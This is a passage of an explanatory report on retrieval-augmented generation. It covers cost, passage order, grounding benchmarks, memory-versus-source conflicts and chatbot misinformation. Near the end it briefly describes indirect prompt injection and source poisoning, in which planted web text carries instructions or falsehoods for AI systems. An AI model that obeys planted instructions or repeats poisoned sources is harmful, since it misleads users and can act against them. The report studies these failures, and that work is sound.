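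Supplying a whole text can lose its advantage over retrieval when the text is very long. In *SagaScale* (2026), which asks questions about complete novels, supplying the whole book was no better than retrieval because many books exceeded the models' context windows. Nearly all models did better as agents running several searches than with a single search. Accuracy fell for every method as the books got longer.

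The evidence suggests the following choices:

| Task | Usually the better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact in a large collection | A few passages | The search usually finds the fact early, and more text adds distractors |
| Answering questions about a text of a few thousand tokens | The whole text | It costs little, and no search can miss the answer |
| Combining facts from a few known documents | The whole documents | A search often misses at least one of the facts |
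| Following the argument or plot of a book | The whole book if it fits, otherwise several searches | The meaning of a passage may depend on earlier chapters |
| Searching a collection larger than the window | Retrieval | The collection does not fit |

Wang and colleagues likewise prefer whole texts for reasoning about books and sets of documents. They add that a long context window does not give a model recent information, so something still has to find and supply new documents.

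### What the extra text costs

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Without any discount, the input costs:

| Input per question | One question | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | $0.08 | $80 |
| 248,000 tokens, the three manuals | $2.48 | $2,480 |
| 1 million tokens | $10.00 | $10,000 |

With the much cheaper models that Hamilton and colleagues used, the average cost per question was 11.8 cents with whole manuals and 0.45 cents with retrieval. Whole manuals produced 7.7 more correct answers per hundred questions, so each additional correct answer cost about $1.47. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the same gain would cost about $31 per additional correct answer. That may be worth paying for a question about a robot's emergency stop, but it is hardly worth paying for a question about a dissertation title.

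Including whole documents is not necessarily slower than retrieval, which saves reading time but adds a search. In the same study, answering a question took an average of 4.7 seconds with whole documents and 5.4 seconds with embedding search, a difference that could be due to chance.

Caching can make it much cheaper to include whole documents. If many prompts begin with the same manuals, the provider can store the results of processing them and reuse those results for each new question. OpenAI charges separate rates for writing to such a cache and reading from it. Retrieved passages benefit less because they change with every question. But even if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a million would cost $1 per question, still more than ten times the normal price of 8,000 tokens.

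An agent that searches repeatedly can also become expensive, because each step processes all the earlier input again. Suppose an agent adds 8,000 tokens of search results in each of 20 steps. Its final input is 160,000 tokens long, but over the 20 steps it processes 8,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1.68 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens without caching, that costs $16.80, compared with $10 for a single million-token prompt.

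### Letting the question decide how many passages to include

Including a fixed number of passages works badly for some questions. One passage may be enough for a date of birth, while a comparison of five companies may need at least five. A system can instead include every passage that a reranker scores above a cutoff. In the library example, a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the catalogue entry, which scored 0.95, and drop the form and the list of papers.

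A threshold on retrieval scores may exclude a necessary passage, such as the one that gives the location of Kalai's university without mentioning him. The scores can also be misleading for a whole subject. Geissler and colleagues found that such a threshold made answers to financial questions worse.

Another approach is to read the passages in batches, most promising first, and stop when there is enough evidence to answer. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) reports that reading them in sequence cut token use by more than half on average. It also found that models tend to give a wrong answer based on irrelevant passages instead of saying that information is missing, so the order of the passages matters.

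A model that stops reading early may miss the answer. If the answer is in the fifth batch and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each earlier batch as sufficient, it will stop too soon about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). It will also miss any later passage that corrects a well-supported first answer. A sufficiency rater can help decide when to stop, but it cannot detect contradictions in unread text.

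### Changing the order of the passages

Most systems list retrieved passages by score, so pieces of a story or an argument can appear in the wrong order. Laitenberger and colleagues restored the original document order. On books averaging 184,000 tokens, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.8% to 93.1% with a limit of 30,000 retrieved tokens. The benefit was especially large with tens of thousands of tokens, when the passages made up a substantial part of the book.

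Jin and colleagues used a different order, with the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end and the lowest-ranked in the middle. Five passages ranked 1 to 5 would appear as 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This made almost no difference with few passages but helped consistently with many. This order relies on a model using the middle of its input less well than the beginning and end, which may not be true of newer models.

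Document order seems safer for a single long text, where the sequence carries meaning, but it removes the ranking and may leave the best passage in the middle. Passages from unrelated web pages have no original order to restore.

### Shortening the text

Compression shortens passages instead of reducing their number. A model can copy out the relevant sentences, as in Du and colleagues' recitation method, or write a summary. Both can omit relevant information, and a summary can also change the meaning. Suppose a catalogue gives 2001 as the year of a degree and 2003 as the year the library acquired the dissertation. A summary that mentions "a dissertation from 2003" misstates the date, and a model that sees only the summary can't detect the error.

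The evidence for compression is weak. Kartal and colleagues included it as an option when they searched for the best pipeline, but none of the pipelines chosen for the six subjects used it. They tested only a tiny share of the possible designs, so they may have missed a useful combination. RAPTOR, a system from 2024, groups passages by topic, summarizes each group, and repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree that covers the whole document. Laitenberger and colleagues got consistently better results when they removed the summaries and searched only the original passages.

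Summaries may still be useful as a guide to the original text. ReadAgent, also from 2024, works in three steps:

1. The model divides the text into pages at natural breaks.
2. It writes a short summary of each page.
3. When a question arrives, it uses the summaries to choose pages to reread in full, then answers.

An agent that uses summaries to choose which pages to reread may skip a page whose summary omits the relevant detail. In Laitenberger and colleagues' tests on long books, ReadAgent, one such agent, used 86,000 tokens on average but scored lower than ordinary retrieval that kept passages in document order and used 20,000. Both used GPT-4o, so agents built on current models may do better.

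Search agents did well in *SagaScale*, which suggests that several rounds of reading can help when the model is free to search again. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) studies agents that move through a document's own hierarchy, such as opening a chapter and then one of its sections. It cites a related system that beat ordinary retrieval on collections about a single field with a clear structure, but not on mixed collections of unrelated facts. An agent can navigate by headings only if they indicate where the answer is.

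### Notes and searchable windows

Agents face the same choice about their own history. When the window is full, an agent usually replaces that history with a summary, a process called compaction. When the window fills again, the agent summarizes the summary along with the newer text. According to OpenAI, each round can leave out details such as why an attempted repair failed, and an agent without that information may try the same repair again.

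OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, instead lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next without repeated compression. The agent can also search earlier windows for details missing from its notes, such as a requirement in an old message or the result of an old test. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for the model within weeks.

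This preserves the original text, so the agent doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter. But notes can become outdated, and a search through old windows, like any search, can return results that are similar but wrong. An agent that tested three versions of a program, for example, may find the result for the wrong version. The agent also has to realize that information is missing before it can search for it. If its notes don't mention a failed repair, it may have no reason to look for the record of the failure.

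## Whether the answer says what its sources say

Even when a search finds text that settles the question and the model can use it, the answer still has to match that text. If an answer cites its sources, a reader can test its groundedness by checking whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

Suppose a model states that Adam Kalai received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and cites his entry in the library catalogue. The entry exists, but it doesn't name a university, so it doesn't support the claim. If the model had wrongly named MIT, it could have cited the same entry, and a reader who checked the entry would not have found the mistake.

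The first check is quick, since it only requires finding the source. The second requires someone to read it.

### A test that reads the sources

Fan and colleagues built *HALLUHARD*, published in February 2026, around these two checks. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. After each of the first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text of the answer.

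An automatic judge then evaluates the answers:

1. A language model extracts individual claims together with their citations.
2. It searches the web for each cited source, in up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence.
3. The system downloads the full text of the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects the parts most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A language model applies both checks. A claim that fails either one counts as a hallucination.

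Downloading the full text matters because search engines return only short snippets. For example, one claim cited a physics review on how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could affect a rare decay. An older judging method had only snippets about leptoquarks in general and rejected the claim. The new judge searched the full text and found the passage that supported it.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages, installation commands and functions. If it finds one, the whole response counts as a hallucination. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the other three fields and sampled up to five claims per response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field for each model.

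### What search fixed

The researchers ran two leading models of late 2025 with and without web search. The table gives the share of claims, or of responses in programming, that counted as hallucinations:

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
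| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped both models greatly on research and medical questions. It did not help GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases or Opus on programming, where the rates rose slightly. Chance could easily produce increases of 2 or 3 points with about 1,500 claims or 600 responses per figure, so these results are better evidence that search made little difference than that it did harm.

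For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each check failed. With search, the share of Opus's claims with a missing or wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The second pair of figures includes claims whose source could not support them because it did not exist. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rates separates the two problems:

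| Model (research questions) | Missing or wrong reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search hardly changed the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that went beyond the content of a real source, partly because it gave more claims a real source. Among claims with a sound reference, the failure rate fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

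The models' choice of sources probably explains much of this gap. Claude cited encyclopedias considerably more often, while GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that cannot open a paper may have its title and subject but must fill in the details from memory. Opus's lower rate may reflect easier sources as well as more careful reading. An encyclopedia article also may not suit someone who needs the original research.

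Reference failures without search seem to have a different cause. In a separate test of 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about invented papers and artworks, but often guessed when asked about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure works because those works leave some trace in the training text, which gives a guess some chance of being right.

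### Errors that return in later turns

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The model receives the whole conversation with each new question, so a false reference in its first answer becomes part of the input for the second and third. On research questions without search, GPT-5.2 repeated 20% of its incorrect first-turn references in later turns (34 of 166), GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 13%, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4%.

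Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Repetition is good evidence that this happens, but it may not explain the whole increase. Opus repeated only 10 of 256 bad references, and follow-up questions can ask for more obscure details than the first question did. In programming, where the follow-ups usually narrowed the task to fixing one function, the rate fell in later turns. A controlled test would keep the follow-up questions the same and correct the false references in half the conversations.

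### How much the rates mean

Without search, Opus had to cite sources from memory, and the judge required every detail of a citation to match, so a hallucination rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of its claims were false. The judge rejected one reference to a physics education article because the citation gave pages 637 to 644 and the article ends on page 645. A wrong page number is a much smaller error than an invented court case, and the human annotators accepted the reference.

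The second check is also open to dispute. One claim cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck to support guiding struggling physics students with questions such as "What principle applies here?" The automatic judge rejected the claim because the book does not contain those sample questions, but another automatic judge and the annotators considered them fair illustrations of Dweck's advice. The first judge was too lenient with a claim about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", accepting a general rule about puns that, according to a human annotator, the court had never stated.

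Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten research answers to measure how often such disagreements occur. The judge matched their agreed labels on content for 87.9% of claims and on references for 97.0%. The students agreed with each other on content for 92.5% of claims, so the judge came fairly close to human-level agreement. In a later check of 100 legal claims, another annotator agreed with the judge on content for 86%.

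These percentages are somewhat less impressive than they look because some agreement happens by chance. If 80% of claims are unsupported, two judges who each reject 80% at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Ten answers are also a small sample. The judge is reliable enough to show that search roughly halved Opus's average rate, but not to rank two models whose scores differ by a few points.

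The judge itself relies on retrieval, so it can reject a sound claim if its search misses a source or its 1,500 words leave out the relevant passage. It once rejected a real appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers online. The average across fields is also hard to interpret because it combines a share of claims in three fields with a share of whole responses in programming.

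### Legal research tools

Search may have helped GPT-5.2-thinking so little on legal cases because much legal material sits in subscription databases. If so, tools built on those databases should do better. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hallucination-Free?*, which also supplied most of the legal questions in *HALLUHARD*.

"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI on more than 200 legal questions. All three retrieve documents from their publishers' collections. Human reviewers counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Westlaw's tool once cited the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure for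 a provision they do not contain. A lawyer who checked only that the cited rules exist would have missed the error.

These rates are per response, while the 33% and 36% for the two models with search are per claim, so the similar figures are not directly comparable. If a response makes five independent claims and each has a 33% chance of failing, at least one fails in 87% of responses. Under the same assumption of five independent claims, a tool that hallucinates in 17% of responses would fail on fewer than 4% of its claims. The specialist tools may therefore have been much more reliable per claim, although the studies differed in how strictly they graded. The tools date from 2024, and their publishers have since changed them.

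### Chatbots that cite the news

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the first check almost on its own. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight chatbots with web search an excerpt from each of 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%.

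In the test, the chatbots often failed to identify a source that was easy to find. The test did not measure how often they misreport a source once they have it, because the task involved no summarizing. People rarely ask a chatbot to find the source of an excerpt, so the 60% figure is not an error rate for everyday questions.

A larger study from October 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, examined answers to ordinary questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found significant sourcing problems, such as a missing attribution or a link that did not support the claim, in 31% of all answers, and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

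Sourcing problems were thus more common than accuracy problems, as one would expect if many claims are true but badly attributed. Broadcasters have an interest in how chatbots credit their work, and they may have judged attribution more strictly than other readers would. Still, the result helps explain how chatbots could answer 88% of multiple-choice news questions correctly in the tests by Suzgun and colleagues, because picking the right option requires no citation.

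### Summarizing a single document

When a citation fails the second check, the model may have misread the source or never opened it. A summarization test rules out the latter by putting the document in the prompt. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard based on such a test. Each model summarizes the same documents, and a program trained to detect hallucinations compares each summary with the original.

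Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe this work, which began in 2023, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They report that even when given relevant text, models still frequently contradict it or add information it does not support. Vectara has since introduced a more detailed version of the leaderboard to keep up with newer models.

Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to use only the supplied text. If a document describes Kalai as a computer scientist and the summary adds that he studied at Carnegie Mellon, the model has ignored the instruction without inventing anything. The objection matters for measuring how often models make things up, but it matters less for retrieval systems, because a company that wants answers based only on its own documents needs a model that follows this instruction.

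Groundedness is also easy to achieve in a summary. A summary that copies three sentences from the document contains no unsupported claims, even if it leaves out the main point.

### Finding unsupported claims automatically

A system that detected unsupported claims before the user saw them could remove or correct them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) tested such a system on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked every unsupported passage. The answers include summaries, replies to questions and descriptions based on structured data, such as a restaurant's listing.

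A first model, the detector, reads the source and the whole answer and decides whether anything in the answer is unsupported. If so, a simple program splits the answer into claims, and a second model, the verifier, is asked whether the source supports each one. The system converts the probabilities of the verifier's two possible replies into a score:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

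If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.5, the score is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Claims below 0.50 go on to repair.

The detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. According to the human labels, 740 of the flagged answers contained a hallucination and 176 did not. The detector missed another 203 answers that contained one. These results come from the best of five training runs, one of which failed completely, so a typical detector of this kind would probably do worse.

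The verifier made many more false alarms. Among the claims that the researchers could match to the human labels, it caught 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported ones, or 86%. But it flagged 2,584 claims, and the annotators had not marked 60% of those. Making the verifier more tolerant by lowering the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.10 helped only a little. It then caught 79% of the unsupported claims, and 54% of the claims it flagged were still false alarms.

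Better benchmarks might lead to better detectors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues examined the existing benchmarks for detectors and found that none had all the properties a good one needs. One of the two largest gaps they identified concerns RAG.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair a flagged claim: deleting it, replacing it with a passage from the source, and having a model rewrite it. The system rejects any replacement or rewrite that introduces names, dates or numbers that are not in the source, or that fails a second check by the verifier. When it rejects a rewrite, it uses a passage from the source if one passes, and otherwise deletes the claim.

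One claim combined a supported statement with an unsupported date:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Original claim | She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. |
| Deletion | (nothing) |
| Replacement | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Rewriting | She could face 15 years in prison. |

Deletion removed the invented date but lost the possible sentence as well. The other two methods kept the supported half.

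Three language models then judged whether each of the 916 answers still contained a hallucination:

| Repair | Text kept | Hallucination found by Qwen | By Llama | By Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion removed the most hallucinations but also the most text, and rewriting removed the least of both.

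The size of the benefit is far less certain. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 points according to Qwen but by only 4 according to Gemma. Of the answers that people had labelled clean, Qwen rated only 26% clean, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%, so much of what the judges still flagged after repair may have been false alarms. Qwen also belongs to the same model family as the verifier, so it may be biased towards the verifier's decisions.

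Repair can also damage good answers. The system changed 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had labelled clean, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text on average. Some of those edits may have fixed errors that the annotators missed, but the study cannot show how many. To reduce the loss of correct statements, a less aggressive system could delete only the lowest-scoring claims, or keep doubtful claims and show them with a warning.

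The amount of text kept is a poor measure of an answer's value. In a restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported sentence about the ambiance with one from the source about a "scattered and overwhelming" menu. The new sentence counted as kept text, although it didn't describe the ambiance. The researchers did not ask people which version of an answer they found most useful. A system that deleted every sentence would have a hallucination rate of zero, so without evidence of usefulness, a lower rate may only mean that the system gives users less information.

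## When memory and source disagree, or the source is false

A fully grounded answer can still be false, as when a model copies a dissertation's year from a misprinted catalogue entry. Comparing the answer with the entry cannot reveal the misprint, because the dissertation itself is not checked.

In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep. According to The Decoder, the claim came from a Russian influence operation, and Perplexity presented it as fact, citing social media posts. If those posts made the claim, checking the answer against them would not have revealed the error.

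### Four combinations of right and wrong

A model that has learned something about the subject can compare the source with its memory. For a dissertation from 2001, there are four possibilities:

| | The source gives 2001 | The source gives 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers 2001 | Both are right | Only memory is right |
| The model remembers 2005 | Only the source is right | Both are wrong |

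A model that always trusts the source gives a false answer whenever the source is wrong, but one that always trusts its memory gains nothing from a search. In one test, GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly from memory and 94% with a correct document, so ignoring the documents would have halved its correct answers. When memory and source are both wrong, the model should abstain, but it can't detect the problem by comparing them if they contain the same error. This can easily happen, because models train on many of the pages that search engines return.

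Suppose memory is right with probability m, the source is right with probability s, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the source with probability

s(1 − m) / (s(1 − m) + m(1 − s))

When a model's memory and a source disagree and exactly one of them is right, it is more likely to be the source if the source is more accurate than the model's memory. If a source is right 90% of the time and the model remembers a kind of fact correctly 47% of the time, the source is right in 91% of these disagreements. For famous facts that the model remembers correctly 95% of the time, the source is right in only 32%. Whether the model should follow the source therefore depends on the question as well as the source.

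### Which side models take

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question first without a document and then with one in which they had changed the answer. The changes ranged from subtle to absurd. A number might be multiplied by 1.2 or by 10, and "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

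| Model | Followed false text when memory was right | Followed correct text when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted valid corrections equally often, but Opus accepted only about half as many false ones. A model can therefore reject more false text without rejecting more valid corrections.

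Models followed the text less often when its altered figure was implausible. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory; the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also followed the text less often when they were more confident in the remembered answer. For every 10-point rise in that answer's probability, the share of responses that followed the text fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

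The way false text is written also affects whether models accept it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first replaced single names in passages, which produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. Most models did accept a different answer when ChatGPT wrote a coherent new passage to support it. GPT-4 gave its remembered answer in 8.9% of cases when two such passages contradicted it, but in 65.4% when one passage contradicted it and another agreed with it. The order of the passages also strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B gave its remembered answer in 33% of cases when the passage that agreed with it came first, and in 83% when it came last. The remembered answers were not always true, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

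Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a similar test on newer models with 450 questions from PopQA. Each prompt included one false sentence, such as one that named the wrong director of a film. The models followed it at these rates:

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
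| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions. GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of the questions correctly from memory, so the false sentence did not always replace a correct answer. But even for the most popular third of the subjects, it followed the sentence 98.7% of the time when it had not yet given its own answer. When it had already answered, it followed the sentence 94.6% of the time for the least popular third and 71.0% for the most popular.

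These rates probably overstate how readily a model would accept a claim from a web page. The sentence came without a source, directly before the question, and a user who writes "The director is X" may want the model to take that as given.

### What instructions and training change

Telling a model to use its own knowledge had by far the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's study, but the study tried this instruction only with false sentences. A model that obeys it would presumably reject true sentences too, which would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

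The instruction may also work less well against longer, more plausible text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with the answers it gave consistently. It kept to its remembered answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed, 71.8% when the passage disagreed and was implausible, and 33.7% when it disagreed and was plausible. For example, if a model answers that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a passage attributing them to Mars's gravity is plausible, while one attributing them to a dance party is not. The plausible passages came from data in which questions had two or more acceptable answers, so when GPT-5.2 switched to the passage's answer, it disobeyed the instruction but did not necessarily give a false answer.

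Wu and colleagues tried using probabilities, rather than instructions, to correct the model. Their system answers each question with and without the document and records the probability the model assigned to the words of each answer. Because these probabilities have very different ranges with and without a document, the system converts them to percentiles and keeps the answer with the higher percentile. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a test that weighted false and correct documents equally.

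With the correction, the model followed false text over a correct memory about 21% of the time, down from about 61%, but it kept a wrong memory despite correct text 17% of the time, up from 4%. At these rates, the correction helps only if false text causes more than about a quarter of the conflicts between memory and text.

Training has a similar trade-off. Because of the abstentions that Yeh and Li observed, the instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 27B did much worse when given a related but unhelpful document. It correctly answered only 8.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 79.5% for the base version. But when given a relevant document, the trained version did better on questions it could not answer from memory, answering 65.2% correctly, compared with 52.5% for the base version.

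Outdated memories may be especially hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text has the least effect on models' answers when the facts change over time or are in dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but that sample consisted mainly of stable facts, such as who directed a film.

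### Viral claims and everyday questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested models on false claims spreading online. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing the fact check. The charity's August analysis lists 39 major errors from the first five months. In one case, a Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then falsely stated that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

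Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. Of the 33 made before publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a window on a Ryanair plane. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The models may therefore have answered without access to the pictures or videos, which is a different problem from relying on a false article.

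OpenAI and Google both said that most people don't use their products through the developer channels Full Fact used. Google added that its Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a later test, but by then Full Fact's own articles were online and the website could have found them.

New articles did not always fix the models' errors. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed its answer after Full Fact published its fact check, but two Gemini models kept describing a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a false statement about Zohran Mamdani, then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

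Full Fact's first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers more ordinary questions. For ten weeks, the charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, including some about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. It rated the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions.

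In the subtler, recurring errors, chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A system that checks only whether a site is reputable would miss both errors, because a reputable page may be out of date, or may be accurate for England when the user lives in Scotland.

### Chatbots, summaries and search engines

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster and NewsGuard compared AI tools with ordinary search. They chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. One leading question, for example, was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. In July, they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok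 and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began with an accurate reply or challenged the premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met all three conditions about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery.

To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. An AI answer failed if it met none of the three criteria, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. This test favored the search engines, because one good link was enough to pass even if a user would never have opened it. That makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more convincing,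 but it may explain part of the summaries' higher one.

Google's summaries debunked most of the false narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, while Google showed one for all but three. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, but this does not prevent failures on new false narratives.

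A caveat near the end of an answer may come too late. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI's answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

### How the tests fit together

Full Fact and NPR tested different situations, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Full Fact asked about claims just before publishing its fact checks, when reliable coverage was often scarce. The narratives NPR tested had circulated for up to seven months, so corrections were probably easier to find. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found in a working paper that AI tools are less accurate when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. A chatbot that debunks three-quarters of established falsehoods may therefore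 do much worse on the day a new one appears.

Studies also differ in what they count as an error. NPR judged the gist of each answer rather than checking every sentence. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the research group Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots. An answer that rejects a false narrative but gives a wrong date could pass NPR's test and fail Forum AI's.

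Changes in refusal rates make it harder to compare chatbots' error rates over time. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, from beSpacific, reports that chatbots in NewsGuard's audits repeated false claims in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to 0% as chatbots gained access to the web. The combined rate of repeated falsehoods and refusals therefore fell from 49% to 35%, even though the rate of falsehoods nearly doubled.

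Lin and Blachez reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (August 2026) that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, close to NPR's result. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

### Planted text

Attackers plant some false sources for AI to find. They can put false passages in pages that a search is likely to return, or hide instructions there that a model may follow as if they came from the user. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection. It can distort the answers of an assistant that only answers questions, and it could do more damage with an agent that can also send messages or change files.

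False articles are published in very large numbers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard says the network aims to influence chatbots rather than readers directly. But the number of articles does not show how many reach users. In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them.

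Claude cited such sites more often in answers where it failed to debunk a narrative than in answers where it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or they may be more common in searches about claims that are hard to check. A citation alone doesn't show that Claude believed the site, since a good debunking may link to the falsehood.

### Defences and their costs

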